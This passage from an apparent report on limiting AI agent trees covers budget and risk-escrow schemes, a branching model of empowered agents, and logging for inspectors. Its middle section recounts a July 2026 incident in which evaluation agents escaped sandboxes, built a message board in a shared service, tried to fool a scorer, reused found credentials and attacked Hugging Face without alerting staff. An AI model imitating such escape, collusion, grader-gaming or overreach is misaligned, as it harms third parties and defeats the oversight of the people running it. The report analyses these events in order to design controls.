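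The spending cap also relies on the model provider to report usage accurately. In a simulation where the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth of it, all of them did, by an average of 138%. An outside check would therefore need to compare the harness's records with the provider's bills.

### Payments that finish late

Even correct division and a lock are not enough to keep agents within a shared budget when they run on several machines. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. A user authorises two payments, and the root agent assigns one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost. Eventually the software assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the root, which gives it to B. B makes another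 payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although every division of the budget was correct.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep an uncertain payment on the books until there is proof of what happened. At every moment, the categories in the ledger must add up to the amount first issued:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

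An "uncertain" amount never becomes "available" again just because time has passed. If nobody can establish whether the payment went through, the system writes the allowance off. This is safe but can leave an agent unable to continue.

Zhu and Wang also prove that if a network splits, the two sides cannot both safely keep the right to spend the same undivided unit, so the system has to assign that right to one side beforehand. The Xerox worm had no such rule, so each half of a split network could replace segments that appeared to be lost. They checked their design with formal models and with two programs they deliberately crashed, and the budget held in those tests. The guarantee requires all spending to pass through a gateway that enforces the ledger.

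*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), by the same two researchers, applies conservation to agents that modify and copy themselves, which is closer to what the proposed bans describe. In its example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. If each inherits the parent's allowance, together they can spend 200. Under the paper's rule, the parent loses its authority at the moment the successors receive theirs, and they share whatever it had left. If it had already spent 30 units, they would have 70 between them. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not restore the 30 units.

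A prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. Under this rule, an agent gets no extra budget by copying itself, which removes one reason to fear copies. But the rule works only where a gateway checks each action, so a copy on a stranger's machine could still do anything that did not require the gateway's approval.

### From counting actions to pricing them

Tokens and money are poor measures of danger, since an agent can delete a database with a short command. Muruaga's proposed gateway therefore limits irreversible actions. However, a simple count of these actions gives a small purchase the same weight as a long-term contract.

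*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes charging each action for the loss likely to remain after any refund or recovery. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate a total exposure of $250,000 a day. A price alert then gave them all a reason to buy at once. When the software checked only each agent's own limits, the group exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, with an average exposure of 2.4 times the limit. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but 1,000 agents reached 48 times the limit.

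With a shared budget, exposure settled at about 48% of the limit for a fleet of any size. The software charged 52% of each purchase's value to the budget, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases, while the average loss was 25%. A full budget therefore represented an average exposure of 0.25/0.52 of the limit. But the budget let through only 14% of the purchases prompted by the alert.

A risk budget has to count the risk of an action before the action happens, because waiting for losses to appear worked less well. Under a rule that halted all agents once losses reached the limit, losses ended 3% over the limit when information was instant and at 2.2 times the limit when information arrived 50 time steps late.

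Mohammadi and Bindschaedler identify pricing as the main unsolved problem. If one event causes many purchases to lose value, prices that treat the losses as separate will be too low. Real losses can then exceed the limit even though the ledger balances.

### Charging for power instead of for spawning

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) gives an agent tree a shared allowance for the probability of a catastrophe and asks when the tree should start using it up. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a live service. It starts subagents to find the fault and draft possible repairs, and some of them start subagents of their own. Most of the subagents work in a sandbox, such as a copy of the code with no network access. Eventually one asks permission to install its repair on the live service.

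In Wang's system, starting a sandboxed subagent uses none of the risk budget. The system deducts from the budget when a subagent is about to receive the power to cause irreversible harm, for example through a password or permission to install software. The developer must first define the catastrophe that the system should prevent. If reading certain data would count as a catastrophe, reading it also uses some of the budget.

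The root begins with a total allowance, δ, held in escrow. For each request, a separate program called the governor first applies fixed rules, which can reject the request. It then estimates the probability that granting the request would lead to a catastrophe and deducts at least that much from the escrow before granting it. If too little remains, the governor refuses. A request leaves the escrow unchanged if the governor refuses it or the agent cancels it before receiving the power. Once the agent receives the power, the deduction is permanent, even if the action turns out to be harmless, and another attempt requires another deduction.

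With an allowance of 5%, for instance, the governor might grant three requests with risks of 1%, 1% and 2%. It could then grant nothing riskier than 1%. A person can help to narrow a request, but a request that a person has approved still goes back to the governor, which deducts its risk from the allowance. This is stricter than a ban with an exception for human approval, under which someone could approve any number of requests.

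### Why the total stays within the allowance

Number the grants in the order in which the governor makes them. Let H_i be the event that grant i causes a catastrophe, and let a_i be its charge. Wang's guarantee has two conditions. Each charge must be at least as large as the real risk, given everything known before the grant:

P(H_i | everything known before grant i) ≤ a_i

The charges in any run must also fit within the allowance:

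a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … ≤ δ

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(H_1 or H_2 or H_3 or …) ≤ P(H_1) + P(H_2) + P(H_3) + …

The governor chooses each charge during the run, so a charge can depend on what has happened so far. The first condition still makes each P(H_i) no greater than the average of a_i over all the ways the run might go. The sum on the right is therefore no greater than the average total charge. Since the total never exceeds δ, the chance of any catastrophe in the run is at most δ.

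The limit holds whatever the shape of the tree. Five charges of 1% exhaust an allowance of 5% whether the five agents form a chain or all answer directly to the root, and however many sandboxed agents help them. The agents' failures don't have to be independent. If the agents tend to fail together, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the sum of their individual risks, so the limit still holds.

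The governor can also divide the escrow among branches. If an agent's share is B, the charges for its own actions plus the amounts it passes to its children can total at most B, which is Ye and Tan's rule applied to probability.

The allowance covers only one run. If a company gave each of 20 independent runs an allowance of 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 64% (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). A legal limit would therefore need to cover all of a company's runs over a fixed period, and someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A 5% risk might be tolerable for a broken website but far too high for a model escaping with its weights. In the second case, a regulator could use the governor's fixed rules to forbid the action altogether.

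### What charging later gains

Wang compares this approach with one that charges for every subagent when it starts and never refunds the charge. If both use the same charges and make the same grants, charging later can never use more of the budget, because only some of the subagents that start receive power.

In a simulation, a parent could generate up to 30 candidate solutions and chose the one with the best score, although the scores were imperfect. The allowance was 5% and each charge was 1%, so charging for each candidate at the start limited the parent to five. Charging only for the chosen candidate allowed more, and 14 was the best number after a small deduction for computing. The average value of the result rose from 0.697 to 0.737, or 5.75%.

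The comparison somewhat favours later charging because real software could refund the charge for a discarded candidate, which would let a parent try five candidates and then another five. The simulation also contains no language models and assumes that the 1% charge is correct.

Wang's results imply that the escrow sets no limit on the number of sandboxed subagents, because they use none of the risk allowance. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace a ban on self-replication. Wang therefore recommends separate limits on computing and concurrency, and a conserved token budget would be a natural choice.

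### The authority reproduction number

Wang also examines what happens if agents with dangerous powers keep creating more agents with dangerous powers and no escrow stops them. Call an agent that has received such power an empowered agent. Each one starts an average of m sandboxed candidates, and each candidate has a probability s of becoming empowered. The average number of empowered children is the authority reproduction number:

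R = m × s

R works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects. If every empowered agent starts ten candidates, R still depends on the share of them that become empowered. It is 0.6 at 6%, 1 at 10%, and 1.4 at 14%.

Suppose every empowered agent independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and let h be the probability that a whole tree causes none. For that to happen, the first empowered agent must do no harm, and neither may any of the trees that begin with its empowered children. Wang's calculations use a Poisson distribution for the number of empowered children, a standard model for random counts with a known average. This gives

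h = (1 − p) × e^(−R(1 − h))

Solving the equation for h and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of harm somewhere in the tree:

| R | Average number of empowered agents | Chance of harm if p = 0.5% | Chance of harm if p = 0.001% |
| -: | :- | -: | -: |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | No finite average | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
| 1.4 | No finite average | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is below 1, the chain of empowered agents eventually dies out. It contains 1/(1 − R) agents on average, counting the first, and the overall risk is roughly p/(1 − R), so making each agent ten times safer makes the tree about ten times safer. When R is exactly 1, the overall risk scales with the square root of p, and the same improvement reduces it only by a factor of about three.

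When R is above 1, making each agent safer does little to reduce the overall risk. With R at 1.4, the tree has a 51.10% chance of growing forever, and in an endless tree some agent will eventually cause harm, however small the risk from each. Reducing p, the risk from each agent, from 0.5% to 0.001% therefore lowers the overall risk by less than one percentage point.

The model also gives developers a planning rule. If each empowered agent requires a charge of r, the average total charge is r/(1 − R), which fits within the allowance when

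R ≤ 1 − r/δ

With a charge of 0.5% and an allowance of 5%, R can be at most 0.9. This limit on R does not replace the escrow, because an individual tree can be much larger than average. The escrow limits every run, whatever the value of R. If each grant requires a charge of 0.5%, an allowance of 5% covers at most ten grants, even when R is 1.4.

Wang extends the model to several kinds of agent, such as planners and installers, and calculates how to get the most value from a fixed amount of risk and computing. The solution sets the minimum value that each unit of risk or computing must add. If each additional empowered child adds less value per unit of risk than the last, an agent should keep adding children until the next one would fall below the minimum for its risk. Suppose the first child adds 10 units of value, the second 6 and the third 2, all after a deduction for computing, and each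 uses 1% of risk. If that 1% must add at least 4 units, the agent should empower two. This calculation limits the average charge over many runs, whereas the escrow limits the charge in every run.

### Adding a depth limit

No real tree grows forever, and a depth limit removes the problem of endless growth. With R at 1.4 and a limit of three layers below the first empowered agent, the average number of empowered agents is

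1 + 1.4 + 1.4^2 + 1.4^3 = 1 + 1.4 + 1.96 + 2.744 ≈ 7.1

If each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is at most 7.1 × 0.5%, or about 3.6%. Applying Wang's equation one layer at a time gives 3.4%, which is lower because the multiplication counts a tree twice if two of its agents each cause a catastrophe.

| Depth limit, with R = 1.4 | Average number of empowered agents | Upper limit on risk | Risk in the model |
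| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 16.3 | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 98.7 | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| None | No finite average | None below 100% | 51.9% |

A limit of three removes most of the risk in this example, but reducing the share of candidates that become empowered works better. If each agent starts ten candidates and 6% of them become empowered, the risk is 1.23% with no depth limit. A depth limit also does not stop one agent from empowering a thousand children, and if m or s is higher than expected, the average of 7.1 no longer holds.

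The layers in this calculation contain only empowered agents. A limit on ordinary spawn depth would also cap the number of these layers, because a tree can't have more empowered layers than total layers. But it would also restrict sandboxed work that adds no risk in the model.

### Where the guarantee could fail

Wang's studies are synthetic and do not estimate the safety of any deployed system. The 0.5% figure is an illustration, and nobody measured m or s in real agents. Wang suggests testing the approach in disposable coding environments and on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, giving each method the same computing budget.

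The proof depends most on the governor's risk estimates, and Wang offers no method for producing them. Even an estimate that is right on average can be wrong for the requests the governor receives. Suppose half the candidates carry no risk and half carry a risk of 2r. A monitor that assigns r to every candidate is correct on average. But a parent may ask for extra powers mainly when a task is difficult, and the difficult tasks may be the dangerous ones. If all the requests come from the risky half, the true risk of each is 2r, twice the monitor's estimate.

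With r at 0.5%, an allowance of 5% would permit ten grants. If each grant really carries a 1% risk, the chance of harm could be as high as 10%, twice the allowance, even though the ledger would show only 5% spent. Subagents can select requests in the same way at every layer, so the risk estimates have to account for how agents choose their requests.

Testing small risks also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). For a risk of 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000. These trials would have to resemble the requests agents make in use, and a new model or a new kind of attack could make the results outdated.

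The calculations with R also assume that agents fail independently, which is unlikely when they share a model and tools. Wang considers a shared defect that is present with probability γ and always causes a catastrophe. If R(p) is the risk calculated without the defect, the overall risk becomes

γ + (1 − γ) × R(p)

With γ at 1%, the 1.23% risk in the first example rises to about 2.2%, and no improvement in individual agents can bring it below 1%. When agents share defects, the escrow's guarantee holds only if the governor includes those defects in its charges.

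The remaining assumption is that the sandbox works. Wang's method counts no risk for a sandboxed agent because it assumes the agent cannot cause the catastrophe, and it encourages developers to start many of them. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of escaping and causing harm, 1,000 of them would add a risk of about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095), and the escrow would record none of it. A flaw in a shared sandbox could be worse, because an agent that found a way out might be able to tell the others.

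## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test sandboxes found ways out and told other agents about them. Hundreds of agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As far as the evidence shows, they cooperated on this scale without launching one another, so limits on launching agents would have restricted little.

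OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes their findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. It could redact confidential details, and it withheld some figures about the experiments.

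### How isolated agents came to work together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had one task and proved its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, many of them probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

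Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get the flag, and some noticed traces of other agents in the shared service. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. That agent then handed out hundreds of assignments.

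The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. They spent much of their later work trying to fool this check, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

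Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest were mostly or entirely GPT-5.6 Sol. The total of more than 70,000 messages and files is approximate because agents split files into many pieces that the investigators had to reassemble. The figure of 700 attackers is even less certain because it comes from a classifier that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could check only part of its output by hand.

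| Date in 2026 | Event |
| :- | :- |
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving one another notes in the shared service, and an internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board, but they let it continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, erases the messages and resumes testing |
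| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
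| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

### How people noticed the agents and stopped them

Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's disclosure attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent" and said the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. Even with those records, the attack looked to Hugging Face like the work of a single system, which suggests that the target of an attack may be unable to count the agents behind it.

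The mass stop early on 12 July probably helped, but nobody has explained it. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of budget at that time. All 11 agents that their analysis identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by then.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led its staff to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

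Shutting down every version of the research model took longer. OpenAI reports that it had shut down the model family's workloads by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. The crash on 4 July was one of the more useful warnings because it forced staff to investigate the shared service. A limit on the number of agents might have kept the service running and delayed that investigation.

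### Whether the agents launched one another

The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI's researchers launched the agents separately. Wijk and colleagues describe several large experiments, totaling tens of thousands of agents, that the researchers began launching on 7 July. All or nearly all of the agents involved in the attack had started with an ExploitGym task. More agents joined the board after OpenAI launched further sets on 10 and 11 July. Neither report describes an agent in the incident launching another or copying a model's weights, though neither expressly rules out either.

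OpenAI says its models can launch a small number of subagents when they have a tool for working together. It contrasts this with the July incident, in which agents on independent tasks communicated through a channel that nobody had provided for that purpose. It does not say whether these agents also had the tool, so some may have launched subagents that the reports don't mention.

The work on the board nevertheless came to resemble an agent tree. Coordinators assigned tasks to agents that were already running, and those agents often delegated parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. But a harness that recorded only which agent started which would have shown about 1,200 unrelated root agents.

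Spawning may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI believes its models learned to seek out other agents partly because cooperation was useful when they trained with the collaboration tool. If so, a developer that never trained its models to use subagents might see less unauthorised cooperation, but nobody has tested this.

### What each limit would have changed

Nobody has rerun the incident under different limits, so the effects below are inferences from the two reports.

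| Limit | Likely effect | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Depth | Unchanged | Every known agent was a root at depth 0 |
| Fan-out per parent | Unchanged | No known agent launched a subagent |
| Concurrency per tree | Unchanged | Each known tree had one agent |
| Concurrency across the operator's fleet | Slowed, perhaps reduced | Fewer agents could have used the board at once |
| Attenuation from parent to child | Unchanged | The agents had no parents |
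| Tighter permissions for each root agent | Reduced, perhaps prevented | Without permission to write to the shared service, agents could not easily have set up the board |
| Isolation between runs | Reduced | Agents could not have shared discoveries, but one might still have escaped |
| Isolation from the internet | Prevented the attack on Hugging Face | Agents could not have reached the company |

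Even a complete ban on subagents wouldn't have stopped these agents from cooperating. The proposed bans on self-replication probably wouldn't have applied, since OpenAI's researchers chose to start the agents. The incident therefore shows a gap in spawn limits, but it doesn't show that a ban on self-replication would have worked better.

An operator could treat the program that launches an evaluation as the parent of every agent in it. A fan-out limit would then apply, but only within each evaluation.

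Separate token budgets would have had a similar weakness. Agents with little budget left passed on their findings or volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, and agents with more budget used the results. The agents could therefore combine their budgets for a joint project even if none exceeded its own.

Restricting permissions would have helped only if OpenAI had done so for every root agent. After the crash, OpenAI removed a shared login that agents had used to communicate. To use the new message board, agents needed only the permission to install packages, which also happened to let them leave messages. A read-only package service might have prevented this. But the subset rule covers only the permissions that an agent receives from its parent, and these agents found other people's credentials on the internet.

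Isolating the runs from one another would probably have made the incident much smaller. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. However, one agent found the credentials and also discovered the first way to extract files from Hugging Face. Another apparently took full control of its sandbox's host machine on its own before reaching the internet. Preventing the attack with confidence would also have required closing every route to the internet.

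### Whether a fleet-wide limit would have been enough

A fleet-wide limit counts every agent an operator is running, whether a person, a program or another agent started it. It would have applied to the July agents, but without isolation it might only have slowed them down.

Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", so that the 1,200 or so that used the board were about 6% of the total. If only 1,000 could run at a time and the same share found the board, it would have about 60 users at once. Suppose also that each agent has an independent 1-in-500 chance of making a rare discovery, such as a set of working credentials, that would benefit every agent on the board. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents makes it is about 91% (1 − 0.998^1200 ≈ 0.91), compared with 11% for 60 agents.

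But OpenAI would presumably still want to finish the evaluation. It could run the 20,000 agents in 20 batches, and each batch could read the messages earlier batches had left. By the end, 1,200 agents would again have used the board, and the chance of the discovery would be back to 91%. If each batch took two days, the evaluation would last 40 days, giving staff more time to intervene. The extra time would help only if staff acted on what they found, and on 27 June they had found a message board and let the run continue.

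A group of 60 agents could also do a lot. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

Even a limit of one agent at a time would not prevent agents from cooperating through stored messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Clearing the storage between runs would help, but agents set up new message boards two days after OpenAI erased the old messages on 6 July. The research model had trained while the earlier board was in use, so it may have learned to look for one.

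The more convincing reading of the July incident is that limits on agent trees count the wrong thing, and that a fleet-wide limit with enforced isolation would have dealt with the problem. Isolation could have kept the agents apart and away from Hugging Face, and the fleet-wide limit would have restricted the size of the group if isolation failed. The incident can also be read as evidence that limits on agent trees are a poor substitute for a ban, because they miss cooperation between separate runs, which could be just as dangerous.

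Most of that protection comes from isolation, however, which is much harder to guarantee than the number of agents, because an operator can count its agents but no test can prove that a sandbox has no undiscovered flaws. OpenAI thought it had isolated these agents, but they exploited flaws in the shared service that its developers did not know about.

One way to combine the two would be to limit how many agents can use the same service. OpenAI could have divided 20,000 agents into 1,000 groups of 20, each with its own package service. If 6% of agents looked for a message board, each group would have about one such agent, which could find at most 19 others. The groups would also need to stay off the internet, because some of the July agents exchanged files through outside websites.

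A limit on how many agents can be connected to each other could work better for a large AI company than a limit on its total number of agents. A provider with millions of customers may need to run a huge number of agents, and a total limit high enough to allow that would do little to restrict any one group. A limit on connected agents would cover both subagents and separately started agents, since either kind can share discoveries.

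### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The changes in OpenAI's plan mainly concern connections between agents, not their number. The company removed the shared package service from the research environment where the tests ran. It now forbids high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. The only exception is a store of saved web content that some tasks need. It also requires those workloads to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. It is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that agents could use to get around these controls.

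OpenAI is also expanding a system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, including when agents or runs coordinate without authorisation. Tools in development would let staff halt every evaluation that uses a particular type of agent or task.

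OpenAI also plans to train the models to resist messages from unverified channels. In preliminary tests, running the models with Codex's usual harness and instructions reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. The same reduction would have left fewer than seven of the 700 attackers, though this is a rough estimate because the agents influenced one another. Even that few could have been a risk, since a single agent was enough to find the credentials.

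The plan does not limit how many agents an evaluation may launch or how many may share a service. If the new isolation failed, all the agents in an evaluation might again be able to cooperate.

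## What a rule based on limits would have to say, and who could check it

If OpenAI had promised before July that no evaluation would run more than 1,000 agents at once, nobody outside the company could have checked whether it kept the promise. Even Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI's offices, could only estimate how many agents joined the attack. A legal limit needs records from which an inspector can work out how many agents ran, what started each one, what each could do and whether any limit was exceeded.

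### The records an inspector needs

Each agent needs its own identity. The record has to show which person or agent started it, its depth, its permissions, and when it started and stopped. The log also needs the limits in force and every change to them. Suppose a company allows a depth of 2 and two subagents at once, and forbids any subagent to hold a permission its parent lacks. One run leaves this record:

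| Agent | Started by | Depth | Permissions | Start | Stop |
| :- | :- | -: | :- | -: | -: |
| A | An engineer | 0 | Read code, edit code, run tests | 09:00 | 09:40 |
| B | A | 1 | Read code, run tests | 09:02 | 09:20 |
| C | A | 1 | Read code, edit code | 09:03 | 09:30 |
| D | B | 2 | Read code | 09:05 | 09:12 |
| E | B | 2 | Read code, edit code | 09:13 | 09:35 |

The log also shows that at 09:04 the engineer raised the limit on running subagents from two to three.

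To check how many subagents ran at once, the inspector sorts their start and stop times, then adds one at each start and subtracts one at each stop. The highest total is three, which is within the limit only because someone raised the limit at 09:04, a minute before the third subagent started. An inspector who saw only the final setting would not know about the change.

Agent E's permissions were a breach because E could edit code and its parent, B, could not. E also ran for 15 minutes after B stopped, so anyone trying to shut down B's branch at 09:25 would have had to find E separately.

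A short program can make these checks for 10,000 agents as easily as for five, but it cannot check whether the permissions column is accurate. A tool such as Bash can allow more than its description suggests, so someone has to examine a sample of entries by hand. If 2% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95).

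Some companies already review samples of their agents' work. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives an example in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that use agents. Dayos, an automation company, has an agent that handles about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of the agent's recorded reasoning biweekly.

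All of these checks rely on each agent having exactly one identity. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity, issued from one central system and tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department. It acknowledges that current authentication systems can't easily handle agents that start several subagents, because those systems are typically designed for a single individual.

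An identity that an agent only claims would be weak evidence. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), a paper on how agents should hand over authority, cites a protocol by Prakash that separates claimed identities from attested ones, which someone else vouches for. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many agents. The opposite trick is a bigger problem for a limit on the number of agents, because 50 agents sharing one identity would appear in the log as one agent. The harness or the model provider would therefore have to issue a new identity at each launch and prevent two agents from sharing one.

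### How software makes the record, and what it proves

Software companies already keep similar records to find faults in programs that run across many machines. The technique, called distributed tracing, divides a job into spans, each describing one piece of work. A span contains its own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. All the spans in a job share a trace identifier. A harness can open a span when it starts an agent and close it when the agent stops. An inspector can then rebuild the tree and count each agent's depth by following the parent identifiers back to the root. If an agent starts a new session and the harness doesn't pass on the identifiers, the new session looks like an unrelated root.

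Anyone with access to ordinary spans can edit them. To make later changes visible, the harness can compute a fingerprint of each entry, which is a short string that changes if anything in the entry changes. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

f_n = H(entry_n, f_(n−1))

H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone deletes the 40th of 100 entries, the later fingerprints no longer match. The harness signs the latest fingerprint with a secret key, which ties the log to the holder of that key.

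But an operator that keeps both the log and the key can delete an entry, recompute the later fingerprints and sign the new version. The log then proves only that its entries are consistent with each other and that the operator vouches for them. If the operator has to send the latest fingerprint to an independent body every hour, it can no longer rewrite older entries unnoticed. It can still leave an agent out of the log from the start, and the fingerprints would not reveal the omission.

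To find agents missing from a company's log, an inspector needs a second record from someone with no reason to hide them. The model provider is the obvious choice, because every hosted agent sends it requests. If the log shows 200 agents using 4 million tokens in a day and the provider billed for 6 million, the inspector should ask what used the other 2 million. The provider could also refuse any request that lacks an agent identity, which would let it count the agents itself.

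This comparison is much weaker when the operator and the provider are the same company, as they were at OpenAI in July. Remote attestation, in which protected hardware confirms which program it is running, could partly remedy this. Tomašev and colleagues propose it for clients who want to check an agent's code before giving the agent private data. An inspector could use it to confirm that a company runs an approved version of its harness. Remote attestation wouldn't reveal a different harness on another server, so the inspector would also need a list of the company's machines and how much computing each one did.

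Companies may object that logs expose customers' data and trade secrets. Checks on numbers need only identifiers, times and limits, so an operator could withhold the rest. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about data without revealing the data. An operator might prove, without disclosing its log, that no more than 20 of the agents in it ran at once. Such proofs take extra time and computing, and they wouldn't cover agents missing from the log.

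### Who answers for an agent three layers down

Records are harder to collect when a chain of agents crosses from one company to another. Suppose a travel firm's agent, A, hires a booking company's agent, B, which hires a payment company's agent, C. The travel firm may have no contract with the payment company, and the booking company may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C, sign a report on C's work and pass it to A. A then checks B's work and the signed evidence that B monitored C. An independent body could certify B's monitoring method.

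The same method could carry a count. Each agent would report one for itself plus the totals its children had signed:

T(parent) = 1 + T(child 1) + … + T(child k)

If B's branch contains 15 agents and another branch contains four, A reports 20, counting itself. An inspector could check A's sum and then choose a branch to examine. But if B signs for 15 agents and runs 40, every total that includes B's count is wrong. The signature only makes the booking company answerable for the false number. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a design proposal, so it gives no indication of how often signed reports would be false.

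Responsibility would pass up the chain in the same way. If C caused a loss, A would claim against B, and B would claim against C. This suits companies with contracts but does little inside one company's agent tree, where a subagent has no money or legal standing. A rule should therefore make the operator responsible for every agent it runs.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, only the company behind the agent could accept liability. Putting a firebreak wherever work passes to another company would give that company a reason to keep track of its agents, and nobody would have to choose the right depth in advance. But like approval prompts, these stops work only if they are rare.

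### What official texts already ask for

Governments have started to ask for some of these records and checks, but not for a limit on the number of agents.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for | Number for agents or depth |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Singapore's framework, from IMDA | Voluntary | Unique identities, recorded delegations, a central catalogue of agents | None in its guidance on agent limits and identity |
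| NIST's draft concept paper | None | Comments on identity, permissions and logs | None |
| EU AI Act, logging articles | Binding for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit | None |

Singapore's framework comes closest to describing the records an inspector would need. IMDA wants organisations to record whether an agent acts independently or for a particular user, and advises that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also prefers using access controls to block a tool over prompting the agent not to use it. But organisations keep these records for themselves. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the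 first version was voluntary, although organisations remained legally accountable for what their agents did.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link those actions to a person's authorization. They are considering existing standards, including SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software. The project would cover agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources, which an outsider would find hardest to count. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on NIST's next steps.

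The logging duties in the EU AI Act cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so an ordinary coding agent would normally fall outside them. The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what each log entry must contain. It does require start and end times for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A company could probably meet the general duty without recording which agent launched which.

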